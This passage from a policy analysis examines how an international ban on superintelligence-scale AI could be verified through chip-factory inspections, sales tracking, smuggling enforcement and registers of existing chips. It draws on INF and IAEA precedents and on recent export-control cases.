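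A dishonest factory could respond by marking good dies as failures and leaving them in the reject pile until it found a way to remove them. Inspectors could catch this fairly easily by retesting a sample of the rejects. In the example above, the factory would report 19,685 failed dies, of which 635 (3.2%) actually worked. A random sample of about 70 would have a 90% chance of including at least one good die. A single false failure might have an innocent explanation, such as a faulty tester, but inspectors could take a larger sample to check.

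The factory might also swap the good dies for worthless pieces of silicon. Many chips have an identifier burned into them, but inspectors may be unable to read it from a badly damaged die. Factories usually cut the wafer into dies on a sheet of adhesive film, then pick off the good ones and leave the failures in place. Inspectors could keep that sheet and compare its gaps with the list of dies sent for packaging.

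The rejects would not take up much space. At an assumed 70% yield, the 4 million Hopper chips would have left about 1.7 million rejects, weighing around two and a half tonnes. Failed dies have other uses, though. The detector team used its rejects to practise gluing and wiring, and chipmakers cut open failed dies to find out what went wrong. Chipmakers would have to log each die they used this way and hand back the remains.

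A factory could also hide whole wafers by reporting that it had started 990 when it had started 1,000, or by claiming that ten had broken. Inspectors would therefore need an independent count of the blank wafers the factory bought, and the factory would have to put broken wafers into supervised storage as well.

### Checking one company's count against another's

Most AI chips need HBM as well as logic dies, and different companies make the two. An H100 has five working HBM stacks, so the factory that hid 635 dies would need 3,175 extra stacks to turn them into H100s. If SK Hynix reported shipping those stacks to TSMC, and TSMC reported no packages containing them, inspectors would find the discrepancy by comparing the two reports.

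Inspectors could do a similar check at the packaging stage by comparing the parts delivered with the packages completed, since each finished H100 package should use one die and five memory stacks. But TSMC both makes and packages the dies for many chips, so a dishonest management could falsify both records, and the memory maker's report would be the only independent one.

The HBM check also has some noise. The 44,450 packages in the example need about 222,000 stacks, so the missing 3,175 are only 1.4% of the total. Packaging sometimes ruins a chip after the memory is in place, and TSMC could claim that the missing stacks were lost this way. Inspectors would need to see the ruined packages as well as the failed dies.

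The memory maker could defeat the comparison by colluding. If it also understated its yield and left 3,175 stacks out of its shipping records, the two companies' reports would agree. Inspectors could still discover the fraud by retesting rejects, counting blank wafers or watching the machines, since those checks do not rely on either company's reports. Collusion would also require more employees to know about the fraud, and any of them might report it.

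Who controls the companies matters more than how many there are, so comparing their records is most convincing when the parts cross a border between states that do not trust each other. Samsung makes logic dies and HBM and does its own packaging, so it could produce all three records for some chips. A government could also order several companies to cheat. China is trying to build every step of the supply chain at home, and the United States has TSMC's Arizona plant and Micron. Comparing one Chinese company's records with another's would not reassure Washington much, and Beijing would have the same doubts about American records.

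### The missile-plant precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted permanent foreign inspectors at missile factories under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for monitoring production.

The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes a system in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each station up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other country, around the clock, for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk in the Urals and the Soviets to Magna, Utah. The inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter but could not enter the plant.

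American inspectors at Votkinsk had a problem much like telling AI chips from phone chips. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles travelled in similar canisters and railcars, and their first stages looked alike. One of the main differences was the SS-25's second stage, which was 20 centimetres longer. The inspectors could weigh and measure any railcar large enough to hold a banned missile and scan the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister to be opened, so the Soviets could never be sure that a hidden SS-20 would get through.

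The arrangement nearly broke down over the X-ray scanner, CargoScan. In March 1990, Soviet officials objected to its operating and safety procedures and sent three missile-carrying railcars out of the plant without letting the Americans scan them, as the Federation of American Scientists also recounts. The US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries spent five days at the site and agreed on changes, and the scanner was working by the end of the month. The Los Angeles Times (1989) had already reported that the complexity of some monitoring instruments was causing delays and that the United States had sometimes engaged in "overkill". Chip inspectors could expect similar arguments, and a delay might cost a chip factory far more than it would a missile plant.

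Gate monitoring would be harder at a chip factory than at Votkinsk because chips are so small. Inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to carry a missile. The 635 hidden dies would fit into less than half a litre, so chip inspectors would have to consider bags and toolboxes as well as trucks. They would also have to check the many legitimate phone chips leaving through the same gates.

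It can be difficult even to tell where a factory ends. SemiAnalysis reports that an overhead track carries wafers between two of SMIC's plants, making them one continuous cleanroom for production. Inspectors who watched only one plant's doors could miss wafers crossing to the other, so they would have to put both plants inside the same perimeter or install a counter on the track.

### The nuclear accounting precedent

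The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers a closer model for counting at each step. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains how the agency verifies that states are not diverting nuclear material. Operators record how much they hold in each area of a plant and how much moves between areas. Their government reports the totals, and inspectors check them by counting items, weighing containers and taking samples for laboratory analysis.

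Nuclear inspectors match their methods to the kind of theft they are looking for. They measure many containers quickly to detect a large amount missing from a few, and measure a random sample more precisely to detect a small amount missing from each of many. For the most sensitive material at declared sites, the IAEA aims for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion. The reject test described above is based on the same reasoning.

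The IAEA decides how often to inspect nuclear material by estimating how soon someone could turn it into a weapon. The interval is usually one, three or twelve months. A chip agreement could set its schedule in the same way. Packaging the 635 dies and building them into servers would probably take weeks, and a prohibited training run could take another 18 days. Yearly inspections would be too infrequent, and even quarterly ones might miss the whole operation, so factories would need cameras or resident inspectors.

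The IAEA already does something similar between visits. Scher and colleagues cite its figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites worldwide. The agency also gives guidance on designing facilities so that they cost less to inspect. New chip factories could follow such guidance, but existing ones would have to fit equipment into crowded cleanrooms.

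Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect, because they come in whole units. A wafer has a fixed number of dies, while an inspector can measure a tank of uranium solution only approximately. But uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can find by wiping a surface, and Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI.

Accounting at declared sites also doesn't reveal undeclared ones. Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons in the early 1990s using secret facilities. Governments then negotiated the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider powers to look for such sites, but many countries have still not adopted it. To deal with secret chip factories, Scher and colleagues rely partly on the equipment controls in Article VI, since such a factory would need machines from very few suppliers.

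### Research on verifying chip production

Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, expect that tracking new chips from fabrication onward would be enough to control them at present. In the worst case, governments could halt production at any factory they could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years. It would become more practical if building a dangerous AI took less computing power, but they expect it would still be easier to find than the small data centres that would then be dangerous.

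Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight proposals for controlling AI and found that six included some form of production tracking, but only three included chip factory inspections. Their table does not list MIRI's November draft as including inspections, probably because the draft leaves its methods to an annex that has not been written. Their optimism is only about technical feasibility, since they did not consider whether Taiwan or TSMC would agree.

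*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rates physical inspection, including of chip factories, as "currently deployable", but adds that inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding kind of AI audit is not yet feasible. Such an audit would combine surprise visits, destructive tests of hardware samples and continuous monitoring meant to detect active deception. A ban would have to guard against cheating by governments, so it might need audits close to that standard.

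MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (June 2025) likewise treats physical inspection as technically feasible but politically difficult. It estimates that fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips. If each had as many resident inspectors as Votkinsk had, logic factories would need up to 600 inspectors. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (June 2025) proposes registering factories and their equipment. Inspectors would visit at random to look for unregistered AI chips on the production lines and check that each machine was still on its declared line.

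Baker's 2023 paper has a more detailed plan, which it offers as an illustration rather than a recommendation. It considers three ways in which a state could make chips secretly:

- A declared factory could report fewer chips than its machines had made. Baker would put counters on the machines or their power supply, monitor purchases of materials and watch the gates.
- A declared factory could contain undeclared machines. Inspectors would compare the building with its floor plans, look for hidden rooms and check deliveries of equipment.
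- A state could build a secret factory. Satellites might reveal the construction, suppliers' records might show unexplained sales, and inspectors could demand access to a suspicious site.

Counters on lithography machines would be especially useful against false wafer counts, because the machines have to expose every wafer many times. Inspectors would need to make sure nobody had tampered with the counters, and software updates from the machines' maker might interfere with them.

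Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes continuous video of important machines but pays more attention to what happens after fabrication, when wafers go to a larger number of sites to be cut up and packaged. Shavit would require secure transport at each step and make the last recorded holder responsible for anything missing. A manufacturer would therefore want a receipt for every wafer it shipped, because without one it might be held responsible for a theft by someone else.

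### Protecting trade secrets

Chip companies would have good reason to fear that inspectors could expose trade secrets. TSMC took years to develop its process recipes, which specify temperatures, gases and timings for hundreds of steps. Its customers also trust it with designs that they would not show each other. The November draft makes the problem worse by relying on the United States and China to verify compliance for themselves. Chinese inspectors could enter factories whose know-how American export controls are meant to keep from China, and American inspectors could enter SMIC's factories. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification risks leaking sensitive information.

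Inspectors could count wafers without learning the manufacturing recipes by working only where wafers enter and leave the line and where dies go into packages. Hidden machines would then be harder to rule out, so the inspectors would also need occasional escorted visits to the rest of the building.

Yield would be much harder to protect. TSMC's customers could use it to bargain over prices, and its rivals could use it to judge how far behind they were. Anyone who knows the numbers of candidate dies and good dies can calculate the yield, even if the factory keeps all its rejects. To avoid revealing these numbers, the factory could enter its counts into a sealed computer that both sides had examined in advance, which would output only whether they balanced. Shavit suggests a similar arrangement for checking AI training records without revealing them. Inspectors would still have to confirm that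 the counts were true, and anyone counting a large pile of rejects could make a good guess at the yield.

Inspectors would also need sensitive data, including design details to tell whether a die is an AI chip and the designer's test program to retest rejected dies. For Nvidia's chips, the monitoring body could have Nvidia engineers run the tests on a machine that inspectors had checked, using dies that inspectors had picked. This would keep the program out of foreign hands but leave some risk that Nvidia had altered it to fail good dies.

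Foundries sometimes admit outsiders. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that companies used to track chips by having employees watch a production run and follow the goods to their destination. But those observers presumably represented a legitimate customer, and a rival government's inspectors would be much less welcome.

The drafts protect company secrets only in general terms. Article X of the September draft directs the ISIA division that handles information to take precautions with commercial and industrial secrets, and directs inspectors on challenge inspections to take "absolute care" with sensitive information. The article does not provide compensation for a company whose secrets leak.

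The INF Treaty's inspection rules, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, let the host country reject a proposed inspector, examine the inspection team's equipment on arrival, and escort the team. On many site visits only the host could operate cameras. Inspectors had to avoid interfering with a plant's work, and their duty of secrecy continued after they left the job.

Chip companies would probably want the INF Treaty's confidentiality rules, with at least one change. The treaty let inspectors disclose information with the permission of their own government. Under that rule, Beijing could authorise the release of what its inspectors had learned at TSMC, and Washington could do the same for SMIC. Nuclear inspectors have done their work without seeing much of the valuable research behind the equipment they check, but Baker considers it unclear whether AI inspectors could.

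## Selling new chips only to monitored sites

Both MIRI drafts also require states to control each sale and shipment of AI chips, because even a perfect count at the factory would achieve little if chips disappeared on the way to the customer. Nvidia and AMD would share this work with the server makers and distributors that handle their chips after they leave the factory.

### Following a shipment

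Suppose a hosting company in Germany orders 32 eight-chip H100 servers from Supermicro through a distributor, and that Germany and the United States have both joined the ban. The order contains 256 chips, 16 times what the company could keep undeclared. It would go through five steps:

1. The monitoring body authorises the sale.
2. The American and German governments give it at least 14 days' notice of the shipment and agree with it on the route, who will hold the servers on the way, and who will receive them.
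3. Inspectors get a chance to watch the shipment. Under the November draft, the CTB must also approve it.
4. Each company that handles the servers signs for them, creating a chain of custody.
5. The hosting company installs them in a declared facility, and Germany adds them to its register.

The drafts differ on the third step. The September draft, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, lets the servers leave once the ISIA has had the opportunity to observe, even if it sends nobody. The November draft by Scher and colleagues requires approval first and sets no deadline for it, so the servers would stay in the warehouse if nobody answered the notice. China could use its veto over the CTB to stop this delivery to Germany, and the United States could stop Huawei from delivering chips to a customer in Shanghai.

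The difference matters less for an ordinary sale, because Article VI of both drafts already requires authorisation. It could matter more when a cloud company moves its own chips between data centres. The September notice rules would let the ISIA watch the move, while the November rules would let the CTB forbid it.

Holding a $25,000 chip for the fourteen-day notice period would cost only about $96, assuming a financing cost of 10% a year. But a chip may go from a packaging plant to a server maker, then to a distributor, and then to the customer. If each of these three handovers needed its own notice, and companies could give it only after the previous handover was complete, the delay would be six weeks and the cost nearly $290 a chip. Companies could avoid most of this by giving notice of the whole route while the servers were still in production.

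The drafts mention chain-of-custody records only in their rules for gathering existing chips, where the monitoring body "may require" them. The body would need them for new chips too, because a state has to update its register only every 90 days. A server delivered just after an update might not appear in it for almost three months, and until then the signed receipt would be the main evidence that the server had arrived.

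Warehouses would be a bigger problem for the industry than paperwork. The definition of a covered cluster includes any set of AI chips above the limit, connected or not, so a pallet of 24 boxed H100s would qualify. Read literally, the drafts would make Supermicro's assembly plants and many distributors' warehouses declared facilities. An annex could create a separate category for chips in transit, with seals and a time limit. Small distributors might still stop selling AI chips rather than admit inspectors.

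Returns would need similar treatment. The drafts count a broken chip as a working one, so a data centre that sent a faulty H100 back for repair would have to give notice again. Operators could keep spare chips on site and return the broken ones in batches.

### Who could buy

Article VI sets a different rule for each of three kinds of sale and leaves a fourth unrestricted. The rules are the same in both drafts.

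| What is sold | Where the buyer is | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | In a Party | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Nvidia sells chips to a cloud company in Texas |
| AI chips | Outside the Parties | Presumption of denial | AMD sells accelerators to a state that has not joined |
| Other chips made at 28 nanometres or finer | Outside the Parties | Authorisation and tracking, with no presumption either way | AMD sells laptop processors to the same state |
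| Other chips made at 28 nanometres or finer | In a Party | No restriction under this article | AMD sells laptop processors in Germany |

Nvidia would have to identify the final owner and site for nearly everything its data-centre business sells. Today it can sell chips to a server maker that has not yet found a customer. Under the ban, a server maker could perhaps still build servers before finding buyers, but only if it kept them in a declared facility and reported each sale. Distributors would be less useful, since much of their business is holding goods until someone buys them.

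The rule on other chips would affect AMD more than Nvidia, because AMD also sells large numbers of processors for PCs and ordinary servers. Phone-chip designers such as Qualcomm would also be more affected, as would the three HBM makers, which sell far more ordinary memory than HBM. The drafts do not specify whether selling a finished phone or car counts as selling the chips inside it. If it did, customs officers in every Party would have to check authorisations for consumer electronics. A general permit for low-risk products, with periodic sales reports, would be more workable than a decision on each shipment.

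An annex would also have to define which buyers count as outsiders. For example, an American cloud company might want to install Nvidia chips at its own data centre in a country that had not joined. The company is based in a Party, but the chips would be where inspectors could not reach them, so the rule's purpose suggests a presumption of denial for such sales.

As written, the rules would bar outsiders from possessing AI chips but still let them get much of the benefit by using the chips remotely. The drafters' notes on Article VI, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, point out that a company in a non-member country could rent AI chips in a member country, where the monitoring body would check that nobody used them for forbidden training. The notes suggest banning such rentals if monitoring proved insufficient.

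### Small sales

Article V lets owners keep small sets of AI chips outside declared facilities. One sentence defines a covered cluster as having more than 16 H100-equivalents, while another exempts sets with "less than 16", so the drafts leave unclear whether a set of exactly 16, such as two standard H100 servers, is exempt.

The exemption also conflicts with Article VI, which calls for tracking "all newly produced AI chips" until they are in declared clusters. Taken literally, that would end small private sales of new chips, though people who already owned a few chips could keep them. But under Article V, states are to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and aggregation of chips, which makes sense only if some small sales continue. The drafters' notes suggest monitoring sales above one H100-equivalent. The rule on 14 days' notice has no minimum size.

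Owners may not combine exempt chips into a covered cluster or rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring, but violations would be hard to detect. Six people could each buy 16 H100s, for about $500,000 a set, and secretly put all 96 in one building. Under MIRI's assumptions about efficiency, this $3 million cluster would reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. The drafters' notes on Article V, also on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, say that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips "may start to become quite difficult".

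Monitoring sales would be easier than searching for the building. If sellers reported each buyer's identity, payment details and delivery address, an agency could look for purchases that had any of these in common. The six buyers could use false addresses or hand the chips over months later, so the agency would also need to visit some small owners and ask to see the chips.

The drafters considered requiring formal registration of every chip above one H100-equivalent, and of every sale of such a chip, but decided against it. They don't expect many loose chips to be unaccounted for once states have catalogued the large clusters, and they expect whistleblowers to help expose new clusters. These reasons are more convincing for chips already in circulation than for new chips, because the number of loose new chips would depend on how many small sales governments allowed and could grow every year.

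Registering new data-centre chips would add little work, because the monitoring body would already have tracked each one from the factory by serial number. After a small sale, the body could keep updating the chip's record and, as Shavit proposes for wafers, hold the buyer responsible for the chip until someone else signed for it.

### Gaming and desktop GPUs

Registration would be a much larger task if it included gaming cards. Both drafts list "GPUs" without qualification in their definition of AI chips, and every gaming card contains a GPU. Both also list NPUs, the small AI processors now common in laptops. The November draft's notes say that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and rely on a cluster's total capacity instead.

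A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents works better for people with one gaming PC than for businesses with many. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the threshold would equal roughly 48 to 160 such PCs. A gaming café with 60 RTX 4090 cards would have the capacity of about 20 H100s. If the cards counted as AI chips, the café would have to become a declared facility, as would a shop with 50 of them in its storeroom.

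One of the drafters expects the annex to treat Nvidia's desktop GPUs marketed for AI as AI chips, since they are often within a factor of three of data-centre GPUs on most measures. The drafter thinks the world could tolerate a ban on even the best consumer GPUs, but that banning ordinary laptops would be extremely costly or impossible. The drafter holds these opinions weakly, and the drafters mostly left the question to the future technical body.

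The choice would greatly affect Nvidia's retail business. If the RTX 4090 counted as an AI chip, the notice rule would require two weeks' warning before a shop sold a single card. If sales were monitored only from one H100-equivalent upward, as the notes suggest, most customers could buy a card as they do now, but an order for three or four would be monitored.

A sensible annex might combine that floor with an exemption for cards in PCs used for games or design work. Gaming cards are worse than an H100 for training large models because they have less memory and slower links to each other. The exemption would still leave some risk, because many owners working together could partly overcome these limits. Both drafts restrict research into training methods that would make this easier.

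### Smuggling under export controls

American export controls are the closest thing to a test of these sales rules. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell its most capable AI chips to China, but smugglers have brought large numbers of them into the country.

Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would make 8,750 clusters of 16. The wide range is worrying because it means governments and chipmakers do not know where many of the chips went.

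In a Texas case, the company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be between 5,000 and 6,500 chips. They falsified shipping papers to conceal what the goods were and who would receive them. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that smugglers bought chips in the name of American and other permitted customers, then had workers in American warehouses replace Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fictitious brand.

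In a larger case, American prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers to China. According to the indictment, they used a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers. They allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers to deceive auditors after the real ones had left.

On December 3, 2026, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about smuggling. Huang said that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, which NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes as a first acknowledgement. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026), but maintained that Nvidia had complied with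 export controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, and about Huang's undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. Whatever the investigations find, the episode shows a weakness in relying on a chipmaker to vet its own customers. The chipmaker profits from the sale, and the people who approve it may have other reasons to trust the buyer.

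#### What went wrong with resellers

The label-swapping scheme depended on a gap in export controls that the MIRI drafts would close. The controls apply mainly when goods leave the country, so a smuggler can buy chips as a domestic customer and try to get them past customs later. Under the drafts, a sale within the United States would also need authorisation, and the chips would have to arrive at a specific declared facility. If they didn't, the monitoring body could notice within days.

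Documents alone would not be enough, because a reseller can forge a receipt as easily as a shipping form. The monitoring body would need confirmation from someone who doesn't profit from the sale, such as an inspector at the receiving site. Given the alleged dummy servers, the inspector should probably also switch on a sample of machines and read the chips' identifiers. Nvidia's new location checks, and those the proposed Chip Security Act would require, might make some of these visits unnecessary.

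In several of the reported cases, the missing chips passed through small or new companies that had little to lose. A government could license resellers, require them to post a bond for each shipment, and bar them from the trade if chips went missing. It could also let Nvidia sell only through a short list of server makers, although the Supermicro charges suggest that chips can be diverted through established companies too.

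Some Chinese access to American chips involves no smuggling. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes an opening statement in which the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, referred to reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. In such cases, the chips may all be in their documented locations, so better custody records would not help. A ban would have to deal with remote use by monitoring what the chips were doing.

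### The AI Overwatch Act

The United States responded to the Nvidia scandal with new rules and proposals for more. On November 19, the Commerce Department tightened its licensing of exports and re-exports to limit overseas access to advanced computing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw no need for further limits on sales of older Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

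Congress was considering a stricter sales rule, the AI Overwatch Act. As introduced, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* would require licences to export certain chips to "countries of concern", including China. The version that lawmakers were preparing to add to the annual defence bill in early December 2026 had three main provisions, as Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes it:

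- Nvidia and other chipmakers could not sell chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) had earlier posted a report that the Senate shortened this period from two years.
- Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. That could include the H200, one generation older than Blackwell, which the administration allows into China case by case.
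- The bill would also address Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries.

According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, the Commerce Department would also have to certify that a licence would not reduce the supply of chips for American customers.

On the day of the hearing, Scott approved adding the Act and two other chip bills to the defence package. Faisal describes this as the last approval needed from congressional leaders. As of December 6, the Act was still not law.

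The Act would create a presumption against selling China the best chips, while the MIRI drafts would create one in favour of selling them to any member of the agreement. If China joined a ban within those 18 months, Congress would probably have to amend the Act before Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips even to a declared Chinese facility. The certification rule could cause further disputes, since it would put American customers ahead of a fellow member.

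### How much would change if China joined

Smuggling into China under American export controls is a poor guide to smuggling under a ban that China had joined. The United States and its allies enforce the American controls, and the Chinese government has no reason to help. In July 2026 it denounced proposed American curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A Chinese company that buys smuggled H100s may be breaking American law without worrying its own authorities.

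Under either draft, China would have to register its large clusters, admit inspectors and prosecute companies that hid chips. Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips legally for declared facilities, which should make smuggled chips less attractive. Much of today's demand for smuggled chips presumably comes from firms that want to train or run ordinary commercial models. Some would still want to avoid the limits on training, and if the agreement capped chip production, shortages could sustain a black market.

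Smuggling by a government would be harder to stop. If the Chinese or American government decided to cheat, it could use its intelligence services, order companies to falsify receipts and stop its police from investigating. The smugglers in the Texas case had to avoid American authorities, so the case is little evidence of how well inspectors would detect smuggling that a government supported.

A ban would also have to work better than export controls do. Export controls can slow China's AI industry even if they let many chips through, because a smaller supply still raises costs. But a single hidden cluster could cause a ban on superintelligence to fail. If the ban stopped 99% of the 140,000 chips in the middle estimate for 2024, the remaining 1,400 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over eight days.

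Today's experience would be most relevant to any country that stayed out of the ban. Its companies would have the same reasons to buy through intermediaries that Chinese companies have now, and its government would have no duty to stop them. Unlike American officials today, members could trace missing chips to the last company that signed for them. Getting the chips back from a non-member would still depend on diplomacy, sanctions or force.

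## Accounting for chips already sold

Sales controls would apply only to chips sold after a ban took effect, but companies already own tens of millions of H100-equivalents. Both MIRI drafts would require governments to find and register nearly all of these chips. Chip designers and server makers would have to hand over several years of sales records so investigators could check what owners declared against what they had bought.

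### Why the drafters want old chips found

Some plans for governing AI would track only new chips, because production is growing so fast that existing chips will soon be a small share of the total. Scher and colleagues respond that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which doesn't fall when factories make more monitored ones.

The existing stock is large, although nobody outside the industry knows its exact size. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI article, estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that 16 million were running. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports a more recent Epoch AI count of over 60 very large data centres, built or under construction in July 2026. These account for about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed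 AI computing capacity, which implies a worldwide total of about 44 million.

That total may be too high, because some of the sites were unfinished. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that world computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, 20 million at the end of 2025 would have grown to about 32 million by mid-2026. The examples below use a round figure of 40 million.

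Suppose a ban failed to account for 1% of this stock, or 400,000 H100-equivalents. Gathered in one place, and under MIRI's assumptions about efficiency, these chips could reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP in about 42 minutes. If the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, they would make up only 0.15% of it two years later, but could still reach the threshold in the same time.

Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration of chips, though it would be easier politically, because some owners would refuse and because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. They also consider remote checks too weak at present. For example, a firmware update could make a chip report its location, but the owner could decline to install it.

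### What the register would contain

Both drafts give each Party 120 days from the date the agreement takes effect to submit its register, and require an update at least every 90 days. For the AI chips in every covered cluster, the register must give:

- the location, type and quantity of the chips
- their serial numbers or other unique identifiers, "where available"
- the interconnects, meaning the links that let the chips work together.

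Inspectors can use the interconnects to help judge whether several sets of chips could act as one cluster. Fast interconnects make a cluster more useful for large training runs.

The list omits the chip's owner and its seller. An annex should probably add both, since otherwise only a serial number would link a register entry to a sale. It should also specify who must report each chip. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. If the owner and the tenant both reported the same chips, the register would count them twice.

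Arms treaties have often started with such declarations. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the parties listed their capital ships and tonnage, and told each other when they replaced a ship. A chip register would need millions of entries, but a few companies could supply most of them. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If that share still held, everyone else would own about 11.6 million of the 40 million H100-equivalents.

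Accounting for chips already sold would fall mostly to American agencies. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of global computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

### What sales records could show

Scher and colleagues would collect sales records for "the previous few years" from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei; start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq; and server vendors such as Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo. Article V of both drafts requires governments to give inspectors timely access to relevant records, but it does not specify sales records or how far back they should go, so national laws would have to.

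Investigators would need records from the server vendors because Nvidia's records often end with a sale to one of them. To trace an H100, they might need Nvidia's list of the chips it sent to Dell, Dell's list of which chips went into which server, and a distributor's invoice to the final customer. If the distributor had closed or thrown away its files, investigators could trace the chip no further.

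Recent records would cover most of the stock. Bogaart and colleagues report that new capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If growth were steady at that rate, the last two years of sales would make up 84% of all the capacity ever sold. But in a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, the other 16% would be 6.4 million, so governments would need older records too.

#### Chips that never reach an ordinary customer

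Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centres, so there may be no ordinary record of their sale. For Google's TPUs, investigators could turn to Broadcom, which sells the finished chips to Google. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

Amazon's chips would be harder to check, because its own subsidiary designs them. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Amazon had deployed 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, about 1.3 million of them at two sites built for Anthropic. The range is based partly on satellite images and Amazon's own statements. Investigators would want firmer evidence, such as TSMC's count of the chips it had made for Amazon.

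#### Whose records to trust

National authorities would see the complete records, while international inspectors might check only samples. Scher and colleagues think the records would still give some protection against secret government projects, because even a classified programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels.

As with factory records, this protection is strongest when the companies are in rival countries. American sales records could reveal Nvidia chips missing from China's register, but there would be no such check on Huawei's sales within China or Nvidia's within the United States. The records would also place smuggled chips in the wrong country.

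Outside estimates vary too much to verify a country's declaration. For Huawei's 2025 production of Ascend chips, You and colleagues cite figures from 200,000 (US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (SemiAnalysis), though the lower figure may include only chips made entirely within China. If Beijing declared 500,000, Washington could not tell from these estimates whether Beijing had hidden about 300,000 chips or none.

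### A worked reconciliation

The basic check is a subtraction. Take an imaginary country whose buyers have received a million H100s, with every other number invented too.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Shipped to buyers in the country | 1,000,000 |
| Minus chips on the register | 930,000 |
| Minus chips certified destroyed | 10,000 |
| Left to find | 60,000 |

Most of the 60,000 chips might have innocent explanations. Suppose investigators trace 25,000 to owners with too few chips to have to register, and 12,000 to buyers abroad who acquired them legally before the ban. Owners say they scrapped another 15,000 before the ban. That leaves 8,000 chips unexplained, or 0.8% of the original shipments. In a single cluster, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours.

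The 15,000 scrapped chips would be hard to account for, because their owners threw them away before anyone issued destruction certificates. Under a strict reading of the drafts, those chips would count as working forever. An annex could accept recyclers' receipts for old scrap, but that would give dishonest owners a reason to forge them.

Chips in storage could cause false alarms. If installation takes about three months, Epoch AI's figures imply that about 4 million H100-equivalents had been sold but were not yet running at the end of 2025. A country that registered only its running machines would seem to be hiding a large number of chips. The drafts avoid this in principle, because they allow a covered cluster to consist of chips still in their boxes.

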